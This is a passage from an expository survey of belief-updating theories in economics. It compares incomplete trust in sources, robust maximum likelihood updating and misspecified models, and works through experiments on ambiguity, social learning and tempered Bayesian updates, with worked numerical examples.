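The first investor thinks a good market produces a good report 16% of the time, and the second thinks 72%. Although they would agree about the market after every report, they would disagree about whether to buy one. If guessing the market correctly pays $100, the report is worth $6 to the first investor and $27 to the second.

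One wrong model can cause two errors. Bohren and Hauser describe a firm that pays to examine new technologies and thinks its tests are more precise than they are. Before a test, the firm overestimates how much it will learn, which encourages it to keep searching. But a good first result makes it too confident in the technology it has found, so it is also encouraged to stop. Correcting only one of these errors could make the firm's decisions worse.

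Agents' forecasts of their own later beliefs can also reveal that they use robust maximum likelihood (RML) updating. In the modified urn, the RML agent assigns red a probability of 33% but, if they forecast with their benchmark prior, expects to assign it 29% on average after learning whether the ball is green. No misspecified model produces this mismatch. Someone who ignores the base rate in the cab problem also shows a mismatch if they really start at 15%, but need not if they privately start at 50%.

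### Incomplete trust in the source

Noor and Yang object that merely asking whether some model exists places few restrictions on the model. They want a plausible reason for the person to hold it, and theirs is that someone has told the person how a source of information works, but the person doesn't fully believe it. The person applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood

τ × (stated likelihood) + (1 − τ) × (likelihood under an alternative)

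where τ, between 0 and 1, is the person's trust in the stated account. If the stated accuracy is 80%, the alternative is a coin toss and τ is one half, the perceived accuracy is 65%. The underinferring person in the opening example could be someone who half believes that the report is as good as its publisher says.

Incomplete trust breaks a property of Bayesian updating that Noor and Yang call *homogeneity*. The posterior depends on a signal only through its likelihood ratios, so making the signal rarer by the same factor in every state changes nothing. In their example, a text message asking for money arrives from the number of a sibling who texts regularly, or from that of one who hardly ever does. The second sibling is far less likely to send such a request, whether or not they need money, so the likelihood ratio is the same. But a scammer might have sent the message, and this is a more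 plausible explanation when the sibling hardly ever texts.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the sibling needs money. A sibling who texts regularly would send the request with 90% probability if in need and 10% if not. For a sibling who rarely texts, both probabilities are multiplied by 0.0003. The person gives 1% weight to the possibility that the sender is a scammer, who would certainly send the message.

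| | Sibling texts regularly | Sibling rarely texts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of need, with complete trust | 79% | 79% |
| Trust after the message, starting from 99% | 97% | 1% |
| Probability of need, with incomplete trust | 78% | 30% |

If lending gains as much when the sibling needs money as it loses when they don't, the person lends to the first sibling and not to the second. The middle row comes from applying Bayes' rule to trust itself:

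updated trust = τ × P(signal if the account is true) ÷ [τ × P(signal if the account is true) + (1 − τ) × P(signal under the alternative)]

Trust in the stated account rises when the signal was more likely under that account than under the alternative, and falls when it was less likely. The overall posterior is the average of the posteriors under the two accounts, weighted by updated trust. A rare signal need not make people more skeptical. Noor and Yang point out that an unusual text from someone who normally calls might suggest an emergency.

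### Which Bayesian properties survive

Noor and Yang derive their formula from the bets a person prefers before and after signals from various stated sources. They start with four properties of a Bayesian who trusts every source completely:

- *Informational sure-thing principle*: if the person prefers one bet to another after a signal from either of two sources, they keep that preference when a lottery with known odds decides which source sent it.
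- *Independence of irrelevant details*: the odds between two states depend only on how likely the signal is in those two states.
- *Homogeneity*: only likelihood ratios matter.
- *Consistency with the prior*: if the person prefers a bet both before the news and after an informative signal, a diluted version of that signal can't reverse the preference.

A person who violates the first property can lose money to a bookmaker. The bookmaker could charge a small fee to swap bets while the source is uncertain, then reveal the source, and the person would willingly swap back.

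If beliefs respond enough to different sources, a technical condition, these properties all hold exactly when the person applies Bayes' rule to the stated likelihoods. Noor and Yang's main theorem is that dropping only homogeneity gives the formula with trust τ and a fixed alternative. If at least one stated source would leave the person's beliefs unchanged whatever it sent, the observer can recover the level of trust and, when trust is incomplete, the alternative. Otherwise the observer can determine only the highest level of trust that fits. The theorem requires at least four states and a continuous range of stated sources, though an additional axiom allows that range to be very narrow.

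The other rules they compare with theirs include the power rule, the mixture of the prior and the Bayesian answer, and Whitmeyer's "affine distortion". The last row here adds their own rule.

| Rule | Sure-thing principle | Irrelevant details | Homogeneity | Consistency with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with complete trust | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Power rule | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
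| Mixture of prior and Bayesian answer | Holds | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Affine distortion | Holds | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |
| Incomplete trust | Holds | Holds | Can fail | Holds |

Cripps's divisible rules also satisfy homogeneity, so an experimenter can distinguish incomplete trust from all these rules by making a signal rarer without changing its likelihood ratio, as Saeed has done.

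The formula also keeps trust and the alternative fixed however the source is described, which suits some cases better than others. Suppose a sender claims that their reports are 80% accurate, but the listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the sender always says "good". Starting from even odds that the state is good, the listener moves only to 66% after "good" but to 20% after "bad", because only an honest sender would say "bad". If the sender redefined the reports so that "bad" became the favorable one, a dishonest sender would switch to saying "bad", and a single fixed alternative would no longer describe the listener's suspicions.

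### Conservatism and confirmation bias

If the alternative is uninformative, like a coin toss, the person's beliefs always move in the right direction but not far enough. They move less when the signal is rarer, because a rare signal makes the uninformative account look relatively better. Noor and Yang proved that this *underreaction to surprises* occurs at every stated source exactly when the alternative is uninformative. No single alternative makes a person overreact to surprises from every source, so incomplete trust explains conservatism more naturally than it explains general overreaction.

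It can, however, roughly reproduce the pattern that Augenblick and colleagues found with cards. Suppose people have a trust of 0.75 and their alternative is that any signal is 64% accurate:

| Stated accuracy | Answer with incomplete trust | Fitted answer in the card experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 54% | 52% |
| 55% | 57% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% | 76% |
| 95% | 87% | 88% |

Two fixed numbers cover all five rows, whereas RML needed a different range of doubt for each question. The fit is worst for weak signals. The two numbers also imply an answer of 53.5% when the decks are identical, but almost everyone correctly said 50%.

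Confirmation bias arises because news changes how much someone trusts its source. In the jobs-report example with a base rate of 70%, someone who starts with equal weight on 80% accuracy and a coin toss will raise the weight on 80% accuracy to 55% after good news and lower it to 43% after bad news, because bad news is less likely from an accurate report than from a coin toss. This is why the average belief in the opening example drifted up to 71.5%. With a base rate of 30%, it would drift down to 28.5%.

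Noor and Yang call this *confirmatory updating*, and show that it occurs when the source is more accurate in both states than the person's alternative model assumes. If the source is less accurate in both states, beliefs drift toward the middle. Someone with a 70% belief who thinks a 65% accurate report is 80% accurate will drift to 67% on average. In the remaining cases, beliefs drift toward the same state whatever the prior. A student who underestimates how lenient an advisor is receives more praise than expected and becomes too optimistic about their research.

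Noor and Yang call the drift toward the middle "average base-rate neglect", but it differs from a prior weight below 1. As with RML, doubt about accuracy alone leaves the prior weight at 1. Explaining Benjamin's much lower pooled estimate would also require assuming that people distrust the stated base rate.

The best-known demonstration of confirmation bias is also hard to explain by incomplete trust. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. Suppose people think a study will find deterrence with probability 60% if deterrence exists and 20% if it doesn't. The likelihood of one study on each side is then proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if deterrence exists and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it doesn't, so everyone should move toward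 believing in deterrence. Noor and Yang show that opposing groups can move apart only if they have different alternative theories of the evidence. They may well have them, but the theory then has to assume that people's opinions shape what they suspect about the studies.

### When people give up a wrong model

An explanation based on a wrong model should include a reason why the person has not noticed the error. Suppose someone believes that reports are 65% accurate. If they later learn the state of the market each time, they may find that 80 of 100 reports were right, a record about 226 times as likely under 80% accuracy as under 65%. But if they never learn the true state and good and bad markets are equally common, they will see about equal numbers of good and bad reports under either accuracy, so the reports will not reveal the mistake. Bohren and Hauser note that models that correctly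 predict how often each signal arrives tend to survive many of the tests economists have proposed for whether a wrong model will last.

Cuimin Ba, one of the economists who ran the experiment with up to 11 bags, has studied when agents abandon one misspecified model for another. As Noor and Yang describe it, Ba's work shares with Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing model the idea that people may reconsider their current model in favor of an alternative when it fits their observations badly. The rare request in the text-message example had the same effect on trust. Noor and Yang's agent, however, considers both accounts from the start and only shifts weight between them.

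Other economists have studied different reasons why models change. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a person has a wrong view of what their actions cause and may abandon it when they see something it can't explain. *Which misspecifications persist*, by Fudenberg and Lanzani, uses an evolutionary model in which views of the world spread if they lead to actions with higher payoffs. A view that fits the data badly could therefore outlast one that fits better if it encourages more profitable choices.

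### Averaging over models or selecting one

Incomplete trust and multiple priors both allow that more than one account of the evidence could be right. A Bayesian gives each account a weight and averages over them, while a maximum likelihood agent uses no weights and keeps whichever account made the news most probable. Suppose both agents think a jobs report is either 80% accurate or no better than a coin toss, and good markets have a base rate of 70%. The Bayesian gives the two accounts equal weight.

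| | Good market after a good report | Good market after a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over the two accounts | 81% | 56% |
| Selects the better-fitting account | 90% | 70% |

A good report has probability 62% if reports are accurate and 50% if they are coin tosses, so the maximum likelihood agent believes it completely. A bad report has probability 38% if reports are accurate and 50% if they are coin tosses, so the agent decides that it was a coin toss and ignores it. This extreme confirmation bias is inconsistent with any Bayesian model that expects only these two reports, because neither posterior is below 70%.

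A small change in the base rate can also change the maximum likelihood agent's answer abruptly. At a base rate of 49%, the coin-toss model fits a good report slightly better, and the agent stays at 49%. At 51%, the accurate-report model fits better, and the agent jumps to 81%. The Bayesian's answer rises only from 64% to 66%. In the text-message example, the maximum likelihood agent suspects a scam even when the sibling texts regularly, because a scammer would certainly have sent the request and the agent gives no weight to how rare scams are.

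Seeing someone's answer change when a signal becomes rarer doesn't show whether they are a maximum likelihood agent or a Bayesian, because both compare how well different accounts explain the signal. If the scammer sent such messages only 10% of the time, the maximum likelihood agent, like the Bayesian, would believe the sibling who texts regularly and suspect a scam from the one who doesn't. A single posterior doesn't distinguish them either, because a Bayesian who gave almost all the weight to one account would answer as if they had selected it. An observer can infer selection from jumps and asymmetries only if they know which accounts the person has in mind. Testing forecasts and advance plans requires less knowledge, because any Bayesian's forecasts must average to the prior and any Bayesian will stick to their plans.

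In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) gave participants two possible models, represented by two carts that each held an urn X and an urn Y. A computer picked a cart with equal probability and then an urn from that cart. Participants saw the color of a ball drawn from the urn and gave the probability that it was urn X. The carts held different mixes of balls, so the same color could be evidence for X in one cart and for Y in the other. Qiao classified over 60% of participants as averaging over the carts and about 17% as selecting the cart that best fit the ball. The share classified as selecting rose to about a third when the classification let groups differ in how erratic their answers were. Aina and Schneider had earlier found selection to be the most common rule, but they showed participants what each model implied.

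These results show that some people select a model even when they know the weights. They are less informative about ambiguity, since Qiao's participants knew that the carts were equally likely. The participants Qiao classified as selectors also gave more extreme answers in a problem where both rules predict the same belief, so the classification may partly reflect a general tendency toward extreme answers. When Qiao paid participants more if urn X had been chosen, the selectors raised their estimates of X by about 8 percentage points and the averagers by less than 1.

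The grouping of signals offers another test. As Kobayashi notes, grouping doesn't affect a Bayesian's posterior. This holds even if the model is wrong, as long as the person keeps using it. But grouping can affect the beliefs of a maximum likelihood agent who discards priors after each signal, as in the example of the two tipsters. Shu and Wu's finding that grouping affects people's beliefs is therefore hard to explain with one fixed misspecified model.

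## Which experiments can tell the explanations apart?

The explanations differ on more than the grouping of signals. The table lists other testable predictions, with departures from Bayes' rule measured against the probabilities in the experiment.

| Explanation | When people should depart from Bayes' rule | When they should follow it |
|---|---|---|
| RML | Some plausible priors made the news likelier than others did | Every plausible prior gave the news the same probability, or there is only one prior |
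| Hypothesis testing | The news was improbable under the prior they had adopted | The news was reasonably probable |
| Incomplete trust | They doubt the stated account of the source, and their answer changes when a signal gets rarer at the same likelihood ratio | They trust the source completely |
| Misspecified model | Their model differs from the experimenter's, but their beliefs still match their own forecasts | Their model is correct |

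Full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating also predict different bets for people who dislike ambiguity. After learning "not green", a maxmin agent bets on red under full Bayesian updating and on blue under maximum likelihood updating.

### Losing faith in a predecessor

The most detailed evidence that people select among priors comes from an experiment about trusting another person's judgment. De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, told students at University College London that a good was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. One student, the predecessor, saw a ball whose color indicated the true value correctly about 70% of the time, and stated the probability that the good was worth 100. Another student, the follower, saw only that number and stated their own probability. The follower then saw a separate ball,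 also about 70% accurate, and revised their answer. Answers closer to the truth earned more money.

There were 119 students in this part of the experiment, each playing 15 or 30 rounds. In a control version, 36 other students saw two balls themselves, with no predecessor. These are the median evidence weights on the last ball:

| What came before the last ball | Ball confirms the first belief | Ball contradicts the first belief |
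|---|---|---|
| A predecessor's number | 0.96 | 1.70 |
| An earlier ball of one's own | 1.30 | 1.00 |

Followers treated a confirming ball almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes but gave a contradicting ball far too much weight. For example, if a follower is 70% sure that the good is worth 100, a contradicting ball should lower their confidence to 50%. With a weight of 1.70, it drops to 36%. The control group did not overreact to contradicting balls, so a general habit of overrating the latest evidence can't explain the result.

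A contradicting ball suggests that the predecessor made a mistake, but this doesn't justify the followers' overreaction, because a Bayesian follower's first belief already allows for mistakes. If a follower thinks that 30% of predecessors choose at random, a high number makes them 64% sure that the good is worth 100, and a contradicting ball lowers this to 43%. The ball also raises the probability that the predecessor chose at random from 30% to 34%, but the drop to 43% already includes this added doubt. A follower who mistakenly counted the doubt twice would end up at 42%, so the mistake would produce only a small part of the observed overreaction.

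The overreaction depended on how much the follower had trusted the predecessor. Followers whose first belief was below 67% gave confirming and contradicting balls almost equal weight (0.97 and 0.96). For first beliefs between 67% and 83%, the weights were 0.91 and 1.68.

### Selecting a prior about the predecessor

De Filippis and colleagues explain the pattern with a rule they call *likelihood ratio test updating*. The follower considers a range of possible values for the share of predecessors who choose at random. They compare how likely their observations would be if the predecessor were sensible with how likely they would be if the predecessor chose at random. If the ratio of the first likelihood to the second is at least some cutoff, the follower adopts the lowest share in the range. Otherwise they adopt the highest. They then apply Bayes' rule. When the ball arrives, they go back to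 the full range and choose a share again.

With a cutoff of 1, this is maximum likelihood updating. Unlike threshold updating, which can keep many priors, it always leaves the follower with one prior from an end of the range.

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100% and the cutoff is 1. A high number is equally likely from a sensible predecessor and a random one, so the follower trusts the predecessor and starts with a belief of 70%. A high number followed by a contradicting ball has a probability of 21% if the predecessor is sensible and 25% if the predecessor is random, so the follower now dismisses the predecessor. The follower's belief returns to 50%, and the ball lowers it to 30%. After a confirming ball, the follower keeps trusting the predecessor and the belief rises to 84%, as a Bayesian's would.

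By contrast, under full Bayesian updating with maxmin choice, the same range implies a probability between 50% and 70% after a high number, and the cautious answer is 50%. A contradicting ball shifts the range to 30–50%, so the follower still says 50% and seems to ignore the ball. A confirming ball moves the follower to 70%.

De Filippis and colleagues fitted these models to the answers, allowing participants to disagree about how accurate the balls were. In the best-fitting Bayesian model, followers believed that 30% of predecessors chose at random. The best-fitting selection model had a range from 0 to 30% and a cutoff of about 1.7, which means followers wanted stronger evidence than maximum likelihood requires before trusting a predecessor.

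A model with more parameters usually fits better, so the researchers generated 1,000 artificial data sets from the Bayesian model to see how much better the selection model would fit by chance. Compared with these simulations, its advantage in the real data had a p-value of 0.008. Full Bayesian updating with maxmin choice did no better than the ordinary Bayesian model. In the journal version, de Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022) also conclude that their findings are inconsistent with full Bayesian updating.

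The selection model explains the direction of the asymmetry better than its size. Suppose a follower thinks the balls are 70% accurate and at first trusts the predecessor completely. The fitted model predicts that a contradicting ball will lower the follower's belief from 70% to about 46%, which is closer to the Bayesian 50% than to the 36% implied by the median weight. The model also predicts that a confirming ball will usually restore full trust in a predecessor whose number was moderately high, but De Filippis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find this.

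### A direct test of trust

In another version with 56 students, the follower judged which color of ball the predecessor had seen. This amounts to judging whether the predecessor had interpreted the ball correctly. The follower again answered twice, before and after seeing their own ball.

The follower's ball reveals little about the predecessor's ball, so a Bayesian's answer should barely change. A follower who is 90% sure the predecessor saw the ball suggested by the predecessor's number should rise to 93% after a confirming ball and fall to 87% after a contradicting one. The median weight was 1.01 for confirming balls but 2.63 for contradicting ones, which would take the follower from 90% to 79%. After a contradicting ball, the most common answer was 50%, but answers varied widely and at least a quarter did not fall at all.

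A simpler mistake could produce a weight of about 2.63. Someone might treat their own ball as 70% accurate evidence about the predecessor's ball, forgetting that it is evidence only about the good. A contradicting ball would then lower their belief from 90% to 79%. But the same mistake would make them overreact just as strongly to a confirming ball, which the median participant did not do.

### What the asymmetry rules out

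These results count against hypothesis testing with a low threshold. If the predecessor is sensible, the two balls disagree 42% of the time, so a contradicting ball is not very surprising. De Filippis and colleagues make this point, but they did not estimate Ortoleva's model, and a high enough threshold would fit the results.

The results also rule out any Bayesian who knows that the follower's ball is independent of the predecessor's mistakes, even one who misjudges how accurate the balls are or how often predecessors make mistakes. But they don't rule out every misspecified model. Suppose a follower starts at 70% and thinks their ball will agree with the predecessor's number 85% of the time if that number points to the true value, and 38% of the time if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the observed median weights for both kinds of ball. This follower expects too much agreement, so they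 treat disagreement as unusually informative.

An experimenter could detect this mistake by asking followers how likely the next ball was to confirm their belief. The person making it would say 71%, whereas someone who understood the experiment would say 58%. De Filippis and colleagues did not ask this. Their control group makes the explanation less plausible but can't exclude it, because people might expect too much agreement only when another person is involved.

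RML can produce the asymmetry if the follower's best guess is that predecessors are reliable. Suppose the follower notices only whether the predecessor's number is high or low. A high number is then equally likely under every plausible prior, so the follower keeps the benchmark prior until the ball arrives. The follower then switches to the most trusting plausible prior if the ball confirms the predecessor's number, and to the least trusting if it contradicts it. If the benchmark is in the middle of the range, the follower overreacts to both kinds of ball by about the same amount. The actual followers overreacted only to contradicting balls, so under RML their benchmark must be close to complete trust.

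The followers' median reaction to the predecessor's number fits this requirement and corresponds to a benchmark in which about 5% of predecessors choose at random. But the median reaction to a contradicting ball fits only if followers also find it plausible that about three quarters of predecessors choose at random. That seems like a lot of doubt, given that predecessors moved in the wrong direction only 3.5% of the time.

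People don't always overreact to contradictions. In another experiment, Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found confirmation bias. Participants acted as if they misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their priors and missed 28% of all signals. A tendency to select priors by likelihood does not by itself predict whether people will overreact or show confirmation bias. The source of the first belief may matter, since followers could blame a contradiction on someone else's error. De Filippis and colleagues also always showed the predecessor's number before the follower's own ball. They acknowledge that they could not have ruled out confirmation bias if they had reversed the order.

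### Betting on an urn before and after news

Experiments based on Ellsberg's urn test the updating rules more directly, but most of them record only which bets people choose. To compare full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating, Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs*, asked which bets people would prefer before and after learning that the ball was not a particular color. According to Dominiak and colleagues, the questions were hypothetical and the answers favored full Bayesian updating. Cohen and colleagues had to assume that people consider only what can still happen, because they did not test this.

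Dominiak and colleagues added that question and paid participants for their choices. Of the 46 ambiguity-averse participants, 35 considered only what could still happen and broke their earlier plan. After "not green", 29 of these 35 bet on the color whose share they knew, as full Bayesian updating predicts for a maxmin agent. The other six bet on the ambiguous color, as maximum likelihood predicts.

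This is weaker evidence against maximum likelihood than it looks, because the experimenters' promise to redraw any green ball made the announcement certain whatever the urn contained. Someone who understood this and followed maximum likelihood would have had no reason to discard any priors and would have made the same bet as a full Bayesian. Dominiak and colleagues mention that Didier Dubois and Henri Prade draw a similar distinction, recommending maximum likelihood when people learn something about the contents of the urn and full Bayesian updating when they don't. The 29 people may have been updating in this way.

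The same experiment provides little evidence of RML among ambiguity-neutral people. Only three of the 11 who departed from Bayes' rule could have been following RML, and even they may have been careless. Of the three ways a neutral person could depart from Bayes' rule, one is to reverse both choices consistently, as RML allows, and the other two are contradictory pairs of answers. Random answers would therefore produce about twice as many contradictions as consistent reversals, close to the actual split of eight to three.

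### News that cannot select among priors

Bleichrodt and colleagues gave participants real information instead of asking them to imagine it. A bag held 200 numbered cards, 66 red and 134 blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Odd and even cards had the same mix of colors. Participants bet on one color in case the drawn card was odd and one in case it was even. They then learned whether it was odd or even and chose again.

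Someone who dislikes ambiguity can avoid it by choosing blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones. However many blue cards there are, this wins with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, one more than choosing red for both. But once the person learns that the card is odd, they hold a bet on blue alone, which is ambiguous. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who had protected themselves this way, 17 switched to red after learning whether the card was odd or even, and only four stuck to their plan.

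The experiment therefore favors theories in which ambiguity-averse people consider only what can still happen, even if that means breaking a plan. It can't distinguish full Bayesian updating from maximum likelihood, threshold updating or Cheng's rule. An odd card has a probability of one half whatever the mix of colors, so all four rules keep every prior.

Suleymanov cites the experiment as evidence that ambiguity-neutral people may not follow Bayes' rule, noting that 14 of 66 such people (21%) violated dynamic consistency. RML agrees with Bayes' rule here, so these violations don't support it. Most of them may also be consistent with Bayes' rule, because about nine of the 14 people switched between blue and yellow, and an ambiguity-neutral person who considers those colors equally likely loses nothing by switching.

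Participants also didn't know they would be able to change their bets. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest telling people in advance, to find out whether they foresee breaking their plans. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* also examines whether people consciously plan to violate dynamic consistency or consequentialism. The answer matters for models in which people make choices before the news arrives, since someone who expects to change their mind might avoid bets they would later want to swap.

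### When the signal itself is ambiguous

In the urn experiments, people don't know the contents of the urn but understand the announcement. In other experiments, people know the probabilities of the states but not the accuracy of the signal. Tang's example of a fair coin and an ambiguous urn is of the second kind.

In the experiment that Tang cites, ambiguity-averse people typically did not lower their valuation of the bet after such a message. This result counts equally against full Bayesian, maximum likelihood and threshold updating when combined with maxmin choice, because all three keep every prior in the coin example and make the bet worthless. RML predicts no change, because all the priors survive and the person returns to the benchmark. But Bayes' rule also predicts no change, and people who ignored the message would not change their valuation either.

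Lin and Payró (2024), in *Updating Under Imprecise Information*, propose a more flexible theory for signals like these. Suppose a person knows which sources might have produced a signal. If a bet would be better than a sure payment whichever source produced it, they should choose the bet after seeing the signal. A maxmin agent satisfies this condition exactly when their updated set of priors contains only posteriors that Bayes' rule gives for some prior and source, or mixtures of those posteriors. In the coin example, the person could mix the two extreme posteriors equally and keep a probability of one half. The theory therefore allows for people who don't lower their valuation, but Lin and Payró concede that some may find it too general.

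According to Lin and Payró, Larry Epstein and Yoram Halevy define what it means to dislike ambiguous signals and test for this dislike in an experiment. Someone might dislike an unreliable source but still update on it by Bayes' rule, so finding such a dislike doesn't show which updating rule they use.

Lin and Payró also give an example of why the design of the signal matters. Suppose a market is equally likely to be good or bad, and *k* is an unknown number between 5/8 and 7/8. Source A reports the market correctly with probability *k*. Source B says "good" with probability 4k(1 − k) in a good market and 4(1 − k)² in a bad one.

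| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian, after "good" | 62.5–87.5% | 62.5–87.5% |
| Maximum likelihood, after "good" | 62.5–87.5% | 62.5% |
| Full Bayesian, after "bad" | 12.5–37.5% | 12.5–37.5% |
| Maximum likelihood, after "bad" | 12.5–37.5% | 37.5% |

Lin and Payró use the two sources to show that an observer can't tell from a full Bayesian's beliefs which source the person had in mind. The maximum likelihood rows are more useful to an experimenter. Source A is the natural one to use in a laboratory, but it sends each report half the time whatever *k* is, so a single report gives no information about *k* and RML reduces to Bayes' rule. Source B says "good" more often when *k* is low, so a "good" report selects the lowest value of *k* and a "bad" report selects the highest. An experimenter needs a source like B to find out whether people select among priors.

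### Rare signals and repeated ones

The tests of incomplete trust vary how often a signal appears while keeping its likelihood ratio fixed. Suppose the market is equally likely to be good or bad, and a source claims that it reports "good" in 80% of good markets and 20% of bad ones. Someone gives this claim a weight of one half, and otherwise expects the report half the time in either market. After a "good" report, they think the market is good with probability 65%. If the source instead claims 8% and 2%, the likelihood ratio is still 4, but their probability rises only to 53%. A Bayesian who trusted the source completely would say 80% in both cases.

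Noor and Yang report that Saeed ran this kind of test in 2026. Making a signal proportionally rarer in both states changed people's average beliefs, even though the prior and the likelihood ratio stayed the same. The power rule, mixtures of the prior and the Bayesian answer, and Cripps's divisible rules don't allow such a change if people use the stated likelihoods, so the result counts against them as complete explanations.

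The finding fits incomplete trust, but other explanations can account for it. A rare signal might push a hypothesis-testing agent below their threshold and lead them to reconsider their prior. RML can produce the effect if people's doubts are about the same size in percentage points for rare and common signals, since a one-point error matters much more for a probability of 2% than for one of 80%. People may also find small percentages harder to work with. An average doesn't show how many participants changed their answers, either.

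Noor and Yang also describe a 2026 experiment by Hu, who compared people's beliefs after signal sequences of different lengths. Someone who is certain how accurate a source is should multiply their odds by the same amount for each additional signal of the same kind, but someone who is unsure also learns about the source from the signals, so that amount can change. Hu found that 95% of participants behaved as if they were not completely confident in what they were told about the source.

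In the next table, the market is again equally likely to be good or bad, and every signal is "good". The person in the middle row gives equal weight to 80% and 50% accuracy. The RML agent's best guess is 65% accuracy, but they consider anything from 50% to 80% plausible.

| Beliefs about the source | One signal | Two signals | Three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 65% accurate | 65% | 78% | 86% |
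| Incomplete trust | 65% | 75% | 83% |
| RML | 65% | 94% | 98% |

All three people give the same answer after one signal. After a second matching signal, the person with incomplete trust is slightly less confident than the one who is certain of the source's accuracy, because some of the agreement might be due to chance. The RML agent is much more confident than either, because two matching signals are most likely if the source is as accurate as possible, and the agent assumes that it is. Comparing the answers after one and two signals therefore separates RML from incomplete trust much better than any single answer does.

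Hu's 95% figure does not show which kind of doubt people had, and may not even show that they doubted the source. In the bag experiments that Benjamin pooled, people responded too weakly to larger samples, and this alone would make them look less than fully confident. This weak response is also the opposite of the jump that RML predicts in the last row. That is some evidence against RML, but not a strong test, because the experimenters had told people exactly what was in the bags.

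### Choosing between two known models

Two experiments have directly tested whether people select one model or average over several. Most of Qiao's participants averaged over the two carts, whereas selecting was the most common approach in Aina and Schneider's experiment, which showed people what each model implied. The difference suggests that how the models are presented affects whether people select or average, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that gives each person one fixed updating rule.

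Some of Qiao's participants selected a model and ignored weights they knew, whereas people in RML select a model because they have no weights. The followers in the experiment by De Filippis and colleagues were closer to the situation RML describes, since nobody told them how often their predecessors made mistakes. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing their results can't show whether missing weights make people more likely to select a model.

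### Has anyone tested RML's own axioms?

None of these experiments tests the axioms of RML. The Ellsberg urn experiments come closest, because they combine known and unknown proportions, as RML requires. But they record choices between bets, while the axioms concern probabilities. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and the benchmark is an even split between blue and green. Betweenness then requires the probability of blue, after learning that the ball drawn is not green, to be between 50% and 67%. Someone who prefers to bet on blue rather than red has shown only that they think blue is more likely than red, so their probability of blue could be 60%, which RML allows, or 90%, which it doesn't.

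De Filippis and colleagues collected probabilities, but their participants had to combine a judgment about another person with a signal about a good. They did not hear a series of announcements that each ruled out different states, so their answers can't show whether people keep the benchmark's odds within each minimal unambiguous event. Testing this requires posteriors from the same person after several different announcements about one urn. The ambiguous part of the urn must have at least three states, so that two remain when the experimenter rules one out.

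## How do maximum likelihood and robust updates relate to Bayes' rule?

RML selects priors by maximum likelihood, then updates them by Bayes' rule. Strzalecki shows that both procedures solve versions of the same problem, in which a person looks for a new belief that stays close to the prior and fits the evidence.

### Closeness to the prior and fit to the evidence

Write *p* for the prior and *q* for a possible new belief. The person chooses the *q* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

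D(q‖p) − L × [sum over states of q(s) × log(likelihood in s)]

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the prior. The bracket measures fit, and it is highest when *q* puts its probability on states that made the evidence likely. *L* is the weight on fit.

In the cab problem, with its 15% prior and 80% accurate witness, these are the totals for four possible answers when L is 1 ("misfit" is the bracket with its sign reversed):

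| Probability that the cab was Green | Divergence from the prior | Misfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (the prior) | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 41% (Bayes' rule) | 0.20 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 100% | 1.90 | 0.22 | 2.12 |

When L is 1, the Bayesian posterior always minimizes the total. The total then equals the divergence of *q* from the Bayesian posterior, minus the logarithm of the total probability of the evidence. The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when *q* is the Bayesian posterior.

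For other values of L, the solution is the power rule with a prior weight of 1 and an evidence weight of L. When L is below 1, beliefs move less than under Bayes' rule, which statisticians call a *tempered* update. In the cab problem, the probability that the cab was Green is 26% when L is 0.5 and 74% when L is 2. As L grows without limit, the rule approaches maximum likelihood, which puts all the probability on the states with the highest likelihood. In the cab problem, the person becomes certain that the cab was Green. If several states tie for the highest likelihood, they share the probability in proportion to their priors. RML likewise puts fit first and closeness to the benchmark second.

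So far the prior weight has always been 1. To change it, Strzalecki adds μ × H(q) to the quantity that the person minimizes, where H(q) is the *entropy* of the new belief, a measure of how spread out it is. A person with a negative μ likes uncertainty and avoids beliefs close to certainty. A person with a positive μ prefers a simple, definite view. For μ below 1, the two weights become

prior weight = 1 ÷ (1 − μ)

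evidence weight = L ÷ (1 − μ)

| L | μ | Prior weight | Evidence weight | Probability that the cab was Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 41% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 46% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 or more | n/a | n/a | 0% |

In the last row, the person dislikes uncertainty so much that they settle on the most probable state, which is that the cab was Blue.

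Pure base-rate neglect therefore combines a taste for uncertainty with a compensating extra weight on fit. Benjamin's pooled data from bag experiments gave a prior weight of 0.60 and an evidence weight of 0.20, or an L of 0.33 and a μ of −0.67. The paid experiments gave weights of 0.43 and 0.38, or an L of 0.88 and a μ of −1.33. On this interpretation, people who were paid balanced the prior and the evidence almost as Bayes' rule requires, but were reluctant to hold confident beliefs. The weights don't test this interpretation, because every pair of positive weights corresponds to some L and μ.

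The mathematics doesn't require L to equal 1. Arnold Zellner argued in 1988 that Bayes' rule is the only rule that loses no information, but he measured loss as divergence from the Bayesian posterior. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, object that the result depends on this choice of measure. By Zellner's measure, even a belief more concentrated around the truth than the Bayesian posterior counts as losing information.

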